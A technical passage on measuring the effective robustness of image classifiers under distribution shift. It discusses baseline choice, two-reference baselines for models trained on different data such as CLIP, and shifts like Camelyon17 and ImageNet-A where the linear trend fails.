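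The paper doesn't make clear exactly which models it used to fit the baseline. The main text reports 78 standard models, but the appendix, which labels every model, lists 88, including eight ResNet-50s that the team trained on parts of ImageNet.

### A toy case with a mixed baseline

The published ImageNet line from the earlier worked example shows what happens if the rule is relaxed. Suppose a technique raises a model's OOD accuracy by 0.2 logits at every ID accuracy. A model with 76% ID accuracy then scores 68.4% on the shifted pictures instead of 64.0%, so its ρ is about +4.5.

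If half of the baseline models use this technique and are spread over the same ID accuracies as the ordinary ones, least squares puts the new line midway between the two groups, 0.1 logits above the old one. At 76% ID accuracy, the new line predicts 66.2% accuracy under distribution shift. The technique's ρ falls to +2.2 and an ordinary model's ρ falls from zero to −2.3, although the models themselves are the same. The table gives the same calculation for other mixtures.

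| Share of the baseline with the technique | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | ρ with the technique | ρ of an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.0 | +4.5 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 64.4 | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| 25% | 65.1 | +3.3 | −1.1 |
| 50% | 66.2 | +2.2 | −2.3 |
| 100% | 68.4 | 0.0 | −4.5 |

The two columns of ρ differ by 4.5 points in every row, because models with the same ID accuracy have the same prediction, which cancels when one ρ is subtracted from the other. Comparing ρ between such models is therefore much safer than making claims about the size or sign of a single ρ.

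Comparisons at different ID accuracies don't have this protection, because a mixed baseline can also change the slope. In an extreme version of the toy case, all the ordinary models have 60% ID accuracy and all the models with the technique have 85%. The fitted line then passes through both groups, and its slope rises from 0.92 to 1.07. The steeper slope absorbs the technique's whole advantage, so every model in the baseline has a ρ of zero. A new ordinary model with 85% ID accuracy would get a ρ of about −3.5 and look unusually fragile. Real collections tend toward this pattern, since the models with the most training data also tend to be the most accurate.

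### How much the rule matters on real shifts

On ImageNetV2, the choice of baseline models matters little. The values that Taori and colleagues list average to a ρ of about +0.1 for the robustness models and about +0.6 for the extra-data models. Adding all 30 extra-data models to a baseline of 78 would raise the line by roughly 0.2 points on average, less than the variation between training runs of a single design.

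On other shifts the excluded models can be much further from the line, as much as 29 points away on ImageNet-R. Fitting the line to all the models there would raise it and widen the scatter, and the standard models would appear to have negative effective robustness. A paper that reports ρ on ImageNet-R therefore has to be more explicit about its baseline than one that reports it only on ImageNetV2.

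What counts as ordinary training also changes over time. AutoAugment was once new, but by 2020 it was part of the baseline. If a method that improves robustness becomes routine, and researchers keep refitting the line to routine models, the method's ρ will move towards zero and older models will fall below the line. A fixed, dated baseline avoids this, but fewer and fewer new models resemble the ones in it.

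### Training changes that move models along the line

Not every difference between models is a reason to keep them apart. Miller and colleagues tested which training choices matter by varying them systematically. For CIFAR-10 they used a ridge regression on the raw pixels, a random-features classifier and a ResNet, which cover low, middling and high accuracy. The variations were large:

| What they varied | Range |
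|---|---|
| ResNet depth | 18 to 101 layers |
| ResNet learning rate | 0.00001 to 10 |
| Number of random features | 1 to 16,384 |
| Training length | every epoch from 1 to 350 |
| Training pictures | 1,000 to 40,000, out of 50,000 |

All these models lay close to the line that the team had already fitted to their main CIFAR-10 testbed, with an R² of 0.99 on the shift to CIFAR-10.2. A badly tuned or half-trained network has lower ID accuracy, and its OOD accuracy falls by the amount the line predicts. The result also held on CINIC-10, which uses ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, and on FMoW, a satellite image dataset whose OOD pictures come from later years. When OOD accuracy on FMoW meant accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, the fit was looser, with an R² above 0.91 rather than 0.99.

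This is stronger evidence than a collection of downloaded models can give, because the team changed the settings themselves. It also helps with building baselines, which often lack models in some range of ID accuracy. Shorter training runs or smaller training sets can fill the gap without new architectures. Miller and colleagues did this for ImageNet, adding many weak ResNets trained for fewer epochs or on fewer images.

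Taori and colleagues had already run the training-set experiment on ImageNet. Only some of their extra-data models were above the line, so they wanted to know whether the number of training images by itself affects robustness. They trained ResNet-50s on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the training set. The smallest subset has about 40 images per class. Accuracy fell with each cut, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change.

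They then reduced the number of classes instead, to 500, 250 and 125. To keep the comparison fair, they tested every model on the 125 classes that all the training sets shared. Again, accuracy changed but effective robustness didn't.

Models trained on random parts of ImageNet therefore belong in the baseline with the standard ones. The experiments are weaker evidence about extra data, because a random half of ImageNet has the same kinds of picture as the whole, whereas a billion Instagram pictures add new kinds. All the training sets were also smaller than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues suggest that more data might start to help only once ID accuracy is nearly saturated. There is also a small risk of circularity, because the appendix labels these ResNet-50s as standard. If the fit included them, they influenced the line they were then found to lie on. This is less of a problem for the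 CIFAR-10 experiments, where over a thousand other models determined the line.

### Separate lines for wildlife photographs

Pretraining on another dataset sometimes moves a model to a different line. The clearest case is iWildCam, where a model has to name the animal species, if any, in pictures from motion-triggered cameras. The training set has 129,809 pictures from 243 cameras. The ID test pictures come from the same cameras, and the OOD pictures come from 48 others with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Because many species are rare, Miller and colleagues measured macro F1 instead of accuracy. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of the species' pictures that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over species.

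They trained ten architectures in two ways, from scratch on iWildCam and by fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet. The two groups followed different lines, with an R² of 0.88 for the 66 fine-tuned models and 0.54 for the 63 trained from scratch. Individual values of ρ are therefore much less certain for the models trained from scratch, partly because the rare species make F1 noisy.

A single line fitted to both models trained from scratch and fine-tuned models would describe neither group. The right baseline depends on the purpose of the study. If it is fitted to models trained from scratch, a fine-tuned model's ρ includes any effect of ImageNet pretraining. Fitting it to other fine-tuned models isolates what a new fine-tuning technique adds. The two values of ρ can have opposite signs for the same model.

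Even within the fine-tuned group, models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seemed to lie above the line for models without it. But the models with the best scores on both test sets used no weight decay, so a positive ρ was again a poor guide to which model to use. For the models trained from scratch, the measurement error was too large to tell whether weight decay made a difference.

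On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, by contrast, fine-tuned ImageNet models fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, only further up. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet teaches networks to cope with varied camera angles, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. They didn't test this. The three datasets show that whether pretrained models belong in the baseline depends on the shift, so one has to plot both groups for each shift to decide.

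### Weak models and models that guess

Weak models extend the baseline to lower accuracies, but they do not always follow the line. Miller and colleagues added several classifiers from before deep learning to the ImageNet testbed, including a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and compared them with a line fitted only to standard neural networks. The weak models were fairly close to the line on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The line predicted their accuracy less well on ObjectNet, the frames of YTBB-Robust and ImageNet-A. The way ImageNet-A's pictures were selected is a likely reason for the poorer fit there, but the team left the question open for the other two.

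A low-accuracy model can also be far from the line for a trivial reason. Suppose a model on the published ImageNet line has 76% ID and 64.0% OOD accuracy, and we replace its answer with a random label half the time. Its ID accuracy falls to about 38% and its OOD accuracy to 32%. The line predicts 28% OOD accuracy for a model with 38% ID accuracy, so the half-random model has a ρ of about +3.9, which is higher than any value in the 2020 list for ImageNetV2. Miller and colleagues use this construction to show that no line can hold for all possible models.

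They therefore make the family of models part of the definition. They say a shift has the correlation property for a family if every model's OOD accuracy is within some tolerance α of a fixed function of its ID accuracy. For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet to ImageNetV2, they conjecture that α is one percentage point for models that minimise the ordinary training error on the original training set. This family includes GoogLeNet but not the half-random model. GoogLeNet's listed ρ of +1.01 is right at the limit, although sampling error in the test set could easily account for a difference of a few hundredths.

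### Near-duplicates, influential models and extrapolation

Least squares weights every model equally, even when some are nearly the same. Of the 88 models with the standard label, 20 are ResNet-50s and 16 are EfficientNets, so two designs make up about 40% of the list. Some models are almost copies of each other. For example, FixResNet50 and its second version have ID accuracies of 79.0% and 79.1% and ρ values of −0.67 and −0.62.

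Model families are spread unevenly across the accuracy range. The published list has seven standard models with ID accuracy above 83%, and six of them are EfficientNets, so the top of the baseline mostly reflects one family. If EfficientNets are slightly more robust than other designs of the same accuracy, the baseline is slightly too high for the other models in that range. A simple check is to leave out one family at a time and see how much ρ changes.

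Models at the ends of the range also have more influence on the slope than models in the middle. Suppose that someone adds one model to a baseline of n models. Its ID logit is uₐ, and it is r logits above the old line. The predicted OOD logit at some other ID logit u₀ then changes by

r · [1/n + (u₀ − ū)(uₐ − ū)/S] / [1 + 1/n + (uₐ − ū)²/S]

where ū is the average ID logit of the old baseline and S is the sum of the squared distances from it. Take 78 models centred on 77% ID accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, so that about two-thirds of them are between 69% and 83%. Now add a single weak model with 20% ID accuracy, 0.3 logits above the line. At 76% ID accuracy the prediction rises by only 0.1 points. At 88.3%, the accuracy of EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), it falls by about half a point, because the line has tilted. One poor classifier at the bottom of the plot could thus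 supply nearly half of the +1.1 points of effective robustness that the 2020 list gives to the best classifier at the top.

EfficientNet-L2 is exposed to this because it is more accurate than every standard model in the list, as are nine other models. Seven of the ten used extra data and the other three used AdvProp. People would most like to evaluate these ten models, but the list has no standard model at their level of accuracy to compare them with.

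A similar problem arose with the most accurate models in the CIFAR-10 testbed, which were trained partly on extra unlabelled images. They were below the line on CIFAR-10.2 but above it on CIFAR-10.1. Miller and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra data caused this or whether the straight line stops holding at such high accuracies. Distinguishing the two explanations would require equally accurate models trained without extra data.

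### Is a fit over hundreds of models necessary?

In the published conference reviews of Taori and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected to the whole procedure, finding it "rather cumbersome" to fit a predictor to the accuracies of hundreds of models. The reviewer accepted that robustness measures should control for ID accuracy but saw no evidence that this was the optimal way to do it. Taori and colleagues had needed two joined lines to fit ImageNet-A, and the reviewer asked what people should do when a future dataset doesn't fit a single line either.

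The best reply came from another reviewer, who agreed that nobody had shown the fit to be optimal but pointed out that it predicts accuracy very well on every benchmark in the study except ImageNet-A. The single line's failure there was informative because it revealed how selecting pictures against one model affects the accuracies of others. Future researchers can be expected to look at their own data before fitting a line, and a dataset on which the line predicts badly may be interesting for that reason.

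The reply is convincing about optimality. A baseline only has to predict the accuracy of ordinary models well enough for the effect under study, and anyone can check that by leaving models out. It doesn't say how many models one needs, but a rough calculation suggests that hundreds are unnecessary for the line itself. If independent models scatter around the line by s logits, the standard error of the prediction is

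s · √(1/n + (u₀ − ū)²/S)

With a scatter of half a point at 76% ID accuracy and the same spread of models as before, the standard errors are:

| Number of baseline models | At 76% ID accuracy (points) | At 88.3% ID accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 78 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Ten models would be enough to detect an effect of two points on ImageNetV2, provided that the models are independent and the relationship is linear. More models are useful mainly for testing those two conditions and for showing how far ordinary models fall from the fitted line. Shifts with more scatter need more models, four times as many each time the scatter doubles. Some existing fits are already small. For example, Miller and colleagues used 39 models for a task in which networks estimate the position of household objects, and got an R² of 0.975.

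Using an existing baseline also takes less work than building one. The 2020 accuracies are public, so evaluating a new ImageNet model only requires measuring its two accuracies and reading one prediction off the fitted line. A research team that moves to a new dataset has to build a new baseline from scratch.

### Newer models and what to report

Using an old baseline also has a drawback, since training recipes have improved. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark on a related question, ran into the same problem. It measures how much ordinary accuracy adversarially trained models lose, which requires standard models for comparison. It uses the best result, the median, and the median of the top ten from public leaderboards, as well as standard models of the same architecture. The leaderboard figures mix many architectures, so they can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. For the ImageNet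 architectures, *VanillaBench* uses weights from the original training recipe in the software library torchvision, rather than the newer weights from an improved recipe. The accuracy loss from adversarial training would presumably look larger with the newer weights.

*VanillaBench* doesn't fit a line or report ρ, so it doesn't show whether models from the improved recipes lie on the 2020 line. Plotting old and new weights of the same architectures together could show this. If the new models are further up the line, they can join the baseline and reduce the extrapolation at the top. If they are above or below it, a refit would change the ρ of every older model, and researchers who refit should publish both lines.

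Miller and colleagues recommend that papers on robustness show a scatter plot of relevant models and give both the ID and the OOD accuracy of any new technique. For the baseline itself, a paper should also report:

- the rule for including models, preferably fixed before anyone calculates ρ, and how it treats borderline cases such as CutMix or ImageNet pretraining;
- the name, training data and two accuracies of every baseline model, so that other people can refit the line;
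- the coefficients, the axes and the typical distance of baseline models from the line in percentage points;
- the range of ID accuracies in the baseline, with a mark against every result outside it;
- the values of ρ after refitting without the largest family, and again without the weakest models.

If ρ changes sign in one of these refits, the range of values is a more honest result than any single one of them.

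## Comparing models trained on different data

A baseline fitted to ImageNet models is easy to interpret when every model being compared was trained on ImageNet. When the models have different training sets, the reference test set is closer to some models' training data than to others'. This became a practical problem with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, because CLIP models lose only about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 instead of the usual 12.

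Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's effective robustness. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures, then trained some networks on the captions and others on the class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line, so learning from text did not by itself add effective robustness. They then trained a network on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, using first the pictures alone and then class names that a simple text search found in the captions. Its effective robustness was close to that of a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and both had more than the ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is robust because its training pictures are more diverse. However, they controlled only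 for ImageNet accuracy, and the YFCC models had never trained on ImageNet.

### The result reverses with the reference test set

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues repeated the YFCC comparison with a second reference. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set.

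YFCC has no class labels, so the researchers made a test set by searching the pictures' tags for ImageNet class names. They kept a picture only if its tags matched exactly one class, and held out 50 pictures from each class that had at least 100. This gave 22,550 pictures in 451 classes.

With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the line through the YFCC models is above the line through the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. With YFCC accuracy on that axis, the ImageNet models are mostly above the YFCC models. The ImageNetV2 accuracies are the same in both plots. Each group looks more robust when the horizontal axis shows accuracy on the other group's training source, because a model is a little less accurate on images from a source it wasn't trained on, and the line then predicts too low an ImageNetV2 accuracy for it.

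A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the logit of every model's accuracy on the shifted set is the average of its ImageNet and YFCC logits, minus 0.5. An ImageNet model scores 55% on ImageNet and 45% on YFCC, while a YFCC model scores 45% on ImageNet and 55% on YFCC. Both then score 37.8% on the shifted set. If the gap between its two logits stayed the same, an ImageNet model with 45% on ImageNet would score about 35% on YFCC and 28.9% on the shifted set. The YFCC model therefore has an effective robustness of +8.9 points against the ImageNet line, and by symmetry the ImageNet model has +8.9 points against the YFCC line. With a baseline that accounts for both accuracies, each model's effective robustness is zero.

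### A baseline with two references

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both reference accuracies at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on one reference test set, y is accuracy on the other, and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted by least squares. The baseline is now a plane on logit axes instead of a line, and ρ is calculated from it as before.

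Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of x and y. Models trained on one source cover few of these combinations because their two accuracies rise and fall together. The team therefore trained models on random subsets containing 5% to 50% of each source, to vary overall accuracy. They also trained models on mixtures, with a share λ from one dataset and 1 − λ from the other, for λ between 0.01 and 0.5. For the YFCC comparison, 54 of the 103 models were trained on mixtures.

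They did the same with LAION-15M, a random sample from a large collection of captioned web images. The table gives the average ρ for 14 LAION models and 37 ImageNet models, and the R² of each fit over all 107 models, including 56 trained on mixtures of the two datasets. "One" means ImageNet is the only reference, and "two" means ImageNet and LAION are both references.

| Shifted test set | LAION ρ, one | LAION ρ, two | ImageNet ρ, one | ImageNet ρ, two | R², one | R², two |
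|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.42 | −0.03 | −1.21 | +0.05 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.48 | −0.65 | −9.45 | −0.54 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 | −1.10 | −7.63 | −0.72 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | +4.24 | +1.77 | −1.90 | +1.14 | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Average | +5.96 | 0.00 | −5.05 | −0.02 | | |

The YFCC models have a smaller advantage to begin with, and it falls from 2.59 points to 0.77.

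In the columns for one reference, Shi and colleagues fit a single baseline to all the models, whatever their training data, rather than to standard models alone. This is why the ImageNet models have negative values. On ImageNet-R, the line runs between the groups, about 9.5 points from each on average. The LAION models' effective robustness would probably be much higher than +9.48 if the line were fitted to ImageNet models alone.

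Pooling also explains much of the low R², because each group has its own line, as the wildlife models did. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) similarly reports no readily apparent linear trend on logit axes when models from a wide range of datasets are taken together. The rise in R² from 0.216 to 0.982 is good evidence that ImageNet accuracy alone cannot predict accuracy on renditions across training sources, but it doesn't count against using a line for models that share one source.

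### Models outside the fit

The average of 0.00 is less surprising than it looks, since the LAION models helped to determine the plane. Models that played no part in the fit are a harder test. The team downloaded some and made others by fine-tuning their own CLIP models on ImageNet. These are the average values of ρ over the four shifts:

| Model | Caption data | ρ, one reference | ρ, two references |
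|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | LAION | +22.59 | +1.30 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION | −1.29 | +2.01 |
| Weight-averaged fine-tuning (WiSE-FT) | LAION | +8.29 | +4.68 |
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | YFCC | +5.98 | +1.26 |
| SLIP, zero-shot | YFCC | +10.56 | +3.19 |
| Weight-averaged fine-tuning (WiSE-FT) | YFCC | +3.30 | +1.63 |

OpenCLIP is a public reimplementation of CLIP, and SLIP adds a training task that uses the pictures without their captions. The plane predicts most of these models far better than the pooled line does. Its average errors are small, but some individual errors are large. For example, the LAION version of OpenCLIP is still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R. That model trained on about 400 million pairs, while the LAION models used to fit the plane had at most 15 million, so the plane's prediction for it is probably an extrapolation.

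WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, keeps more of its advantage than the others. With LAION, its advantage is 4.68 points overall, with +10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch and +7.4 on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because they cannot tell what the training distribution of an averaged model is. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrinks, from 9.6 points with one reference to 2.7 with two.

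### Does the second reference remove a confounder or a benefit?

Shi and colleagues think ImageNet accuracy understates how well a web-trained model classifies ordinary pictures. If so, the model's apparent robustness is partly a measurement error, which the second reference corrects. The reversal with YFCC strongly supports this view, since two groups of models can't each be more robust than the other.

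Alternatively, accuracy on a LAION test set may itself be a result of broad training data. If LAION contains drawings, training on it raises accuracy on both LAION's test images and ImageNet-Sketch. Holding LAION accuracy fixed then removes part of the benefit that Fang and colleagues were trying to explain.

A near-zero ρ for both groups cannot distinguish between these, because w₂ can adjust to fit a constant gap between the groups. Suppose that, at equal ImageNet accuracy, LAION models are always c logits better than ImageNet models on the shifted set and d logits better on the LAION test set, and that the lines within each group are parallel. A plane with w₂ = c/d then passes through both groups exactly. With c = 1.0 and d = 0.8, w₂ is 1.25. If a new technique gave every LAION model another 0.2 logits on the shifted set alone, the fitted w₂ would rise to 1.5 and ρ would still be zero.

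Only the models trained on mixtures can test such a fit. They stay on the plane if changing the mix moves the LAION logit and the OOD logit in proportion, which is roughly what happens. When Shi and colleagues left these models out of the fit, the plane still predicted their accuracies with average errors of 0.5 to 2.9 points, the largest for LAION on ObjectNet. Including them roughly halved that largest error, to 1.5 points. So the plane does more than cancel the difference between two groups, but a real benefit that rises with LAION accuracy would also pass this test.

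Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, had already trained CLIP models on mixtures of data, using ImageNet as the only reference test set. Models trained on half YFCC and half LAION followed a line between the lines for the two sources. Nguyen and colleagues agree that "in-distribution" has no clear meaning for web-trained models, so they drop the requirement that the reference test set be in-distribution. They define a shift as a difference between two related test sets, such as ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, and consider a model ideal if it is equally accurate on both, as people are. This definition does not involve training data, so there is no mismatch to correct.

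Much of the dispute is therefore about what ρ should measure. Someone choosing a model to label both photographs and sketches wants the one that loses less accuracy between them, whatever data it was trained on. A researcher asking whether CLIP's training method generalises better than ordinary classification has to remove the effect of the training data, which is impossible with a single reference.

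An experiment with another purpose gives some idea of how much mismatch matters. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on about 200 million LAION images, with and without the ImageNet training set. Adding ImageNet raised accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7% on the ImageNet test set and from 54.2% to 59.7% on ImageNetV2. Against the ImageNetV2 line from the earlier worked example, ρ falls from about +5.0 to +3.9, so most of the advantage remained after the mismatch was reduced. However, ImageNet made up under 1% of the training images, so some mismatch surely remained.

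### Are the shifted test sets new to web-trained models?

Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that ImageNet-Sketch, though unlike ImageNet, may resemble LAION. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that CLIP's good results on natural shifts may come from overlap with web training data.

Near-duplicates of test images in the training data explain little of the high effective robustness of models trained on LAION. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. They then removed every training picture that was more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet training picture was, 8.3 million in total. A model trained on the remaining pictures scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2% without the removal. Its ImageNet accuracy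 was 68.3%, at which the line fitted to ImageNet models predicts roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so its ρ is still about +31.

Removing a whole style of picture has a much larger effect than the pruning, which had left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers to 98% precision, which left 57 million natural pictures, and trained CLIP on those alone. The table compares this model with others trained on the same number of pictures.

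| Training pictures (57 million each) | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6 | 40.7 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |

Removing renditions from the training data cuts accuracy on renditions by nearly half and barely changes accuracy on natural pictures. When some misfiled pictures are removed from the test sets, the model trained only on natural pictures drops further, to 17.8% on renditions. In plots of effective robustness, it is also well below the other LAION models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It matches them on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so exposure to renditions does not explain all of the advantage of web data.

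By the same classifiers' estimates, 8 to 14% of LAION pictures are renditions. If the LAION test set, the second reference, has a similar share, accuracy on it partly measures skill with renditions, and controlling for it removes some of what ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are meant to measure. One could check this by removing the renditions from the LAION test set and refitting the plane. If the LAION models then rose well above the plane on ImageNet-R, the original plane had hidden the benefit of their training on renditions. If they stayed near it, the confounder explanation would be much stronger.

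### When two references are usable

The two-reference ρ requires a test set from each model's training source. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so ρ cannot be computed for the models that started the discussion. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two sources differ less from each other than from the shifted set. This is more plausible for YFCC and ImageNet, which both come largely from Flickr, than for pairs that include LAION. Adding a third source would mean adding a third accuracy to the formula and training many more models.

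For models that share a training set, they advise against replacing the single reference. The two methods can rank such models differently. Among the 14 LAION models on ImageNetV2, the rankings have a correlation of −0.49 (Kendall's measure, which runs from −1 to 1), so a model that ranks high by one method tends to rank low by the other. These models are all close to the plane on ImageNetV2, so most of the ranking may be noise.

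*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) cites the two-reference work but still uses a single-reference baseline, predicting OOD accuracy only from accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset. A paper that compares training sources this way should at least repeat the comparison with a reference from the other source, where one exists. If the order of the models reverses, as it did for YFCC and ImageNet, a single-reference ρ cannot show which training data makes models more robust.

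## Distribution shifts on which the line bends or disappears

ρ is useful only if ordinary models stay close to the fitted line. Least squares fits a line to any set of points, so one can calculate ρ even when ID accuracy barely predicts OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues checked how closely models follow the line for many pairs of test sets and got the following fits on probit axes. The last column is √(1 − R²), the typical distance from the line as a share of the spread in OOD accuracy.

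| Training data | Shifted test set | R² | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise with the pictures' covariance | 0.93 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise, equal in every direction | 0.44 | 75% |
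| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 6% |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 13% |
| Rendered household objects | Altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 16% |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 34% |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 68% |

STL-10, another set of small images, shares nine classes with CIFAR-10. The wildlife data have two rows because pretrained models fall on a separate line.

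Where R² is above 0.98, ρ is usually precise enough to detect an effect of a few points. With Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, ρ mostly reflects scatter around the line, because knowing a model's ID accuracy reduces the typical error in predicting its OOD accuracy by only about a quarter. A model far above that line may well resist noise, but many ordinary models may too, so comparing it directly with its unmodified counterpart is more informative.

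The kind of shift doesn't determine how well a line will fit. Fog and Gaussian noise are both simple edits to the same pictures, yet fog gives a precise line and Gaussian noise gives hardly any. A change in covariance probably explains part of this difference. Miller and colleagues don't explain why every corruption they tried gives a straighter trend for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models. They also found a less regular trend on the wildlife task when they split the ID pictures differently between training and testing. Researchers therefore have to plot standard models for each combination of training data and test sets.

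A low R² can also come from the choice of models. Suppose a shift has an R² of 0.90 over a wide range of ID accuracies. If someone keeps only models from a tenth of that range and the scatter around the line stays the same, R² falls to about 0.08. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, criticise a benchmark study for this reason. The study reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but every method had been tuned for ID accuracy and the resulting models all scored 98–99%, a range too narrow to show whether there is a line.

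### Tissue slides from another hospital

Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset, is the clearest natural shift on which ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a line. The patches from the new hospital differ from the training patches mainly in how the laboratory stained and scanned the tissue. Models with 95% ID accuracy have OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. If they were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be 13 points, so an effective robustness (ρ) of +15 points would be unremarkable.

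Miller and colleagues looked for the source of the variation. It remained large after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so randomness between runs doesn't fully explain it. Starting from ImageNet weights didn't strengthen the correlation. Strong random augmentation of the training images reduced the variation considerably but didn't eliminate it.

Repetition in the data may contribute. Patches from the same slide look alike, so a large test set may contain few independent examples. To study this, Miller and colleagues built artificial CIFAR-10 sets by making many altered copies of a few pictures. OOD accuracy became more variable, and the effect was much larger when the test set was repetitive than when the training set was.

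The usual confidence intervals are calculated as if the patches were independent. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 85,054 patches in the OOD test set. If all were independent, an accuracy of 75% would be uncertain by only 0.3 points either way. If together they carried only as much information as 100 independent patches, it would be uncertain by 8.5 points. Even an error that large wouldn't account for a range of 45 points.

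Teney and colleagues found a pattern in the scatter by retraining only the last layer of ten DenseNet networks, which the dataset's makers had trained from different random starts. They used ten random seeds and one to ten epochs for each network, producing 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers built from it that had higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although the differences in ID accuracy were small.

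To cover a wider range, they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty when two members of a group responded to the same features. This made the downward trend much clearer. For some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell. These deliberately unusual classifiers don't belong in a baseline of standard models, but the first 1,000 had ordinary training.

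When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical column, which gives no usable baseline. On Camelyon17, ρ is therefore closer to undefined than to imprecise. A baseline fitted to checkpoints of one network would slope down, and one fitted to many networks would depend on which networks were sampled.

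### The bend on ImageNet-A

Model accuracies on ImageNet-A follow a regular pattern, but it bends sharply at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 that the dataset's makers used to select the images, so Taori and colleagues fit a separate line on each side of the bend.

Selecting the pictures by whether a model gets them wrong is enough to produce this shape. Suppose a ResNet-50 is right on 92% of a large set of pictures, and someone keeps only the 8% it gets wrong. Suppose also that a better model gets right everything that a worse one does. Every model weaker than the ResNet-50 then scores zero on the remaining pictures. A model with 93% accuracy on the full set gets one of the eight remaining points, or 12.5%, and a model with 94% gets 25%. Above 92%, each extra point of ID accuracy adds 12.5 points of OOD accuracy.

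The real pictures came from several websites instead of the ImageNet test set, so the numbers needn't match. But the measured slope above the bend is similarly steep, at least 8 points for each point on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering against one model doesn't necessarily make a test hard for later ones. They point to Swag, a language test whose makers also filtered its questions against existing models. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT reached 86%.

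The two-part line fits the accuracies well, but ρ is still hard to interpret. Below the bend, nearly all models have a ρ near zero because they all score near chance on the shifted test set. Above it, the steep slope magnifies errors in ID accuracy. The 200 classes have 10,000 ID test images, so an ID accuracy of 94% is uncertain by about half a point. With a slope of 8, that alone makes the predicted accuracy under shift uncertain by roughly four points.

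A more basic problem is that ρ can be misleading on ImageNet-A, because part of it measures how different a model is from one particular ResNet-50. In the example, suppose a second model has 92% ID accuracy and its mistakes only partly overlap with the ResNet-50's. If it is right on two of the eight points that the ResNet-50 misses, it scores 25% on the filtered pictures, while the baseline predicts zero. Its ρ is large and positive only because nobody filtered the pictures against it.

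### Shortcuts that reverse under the shift

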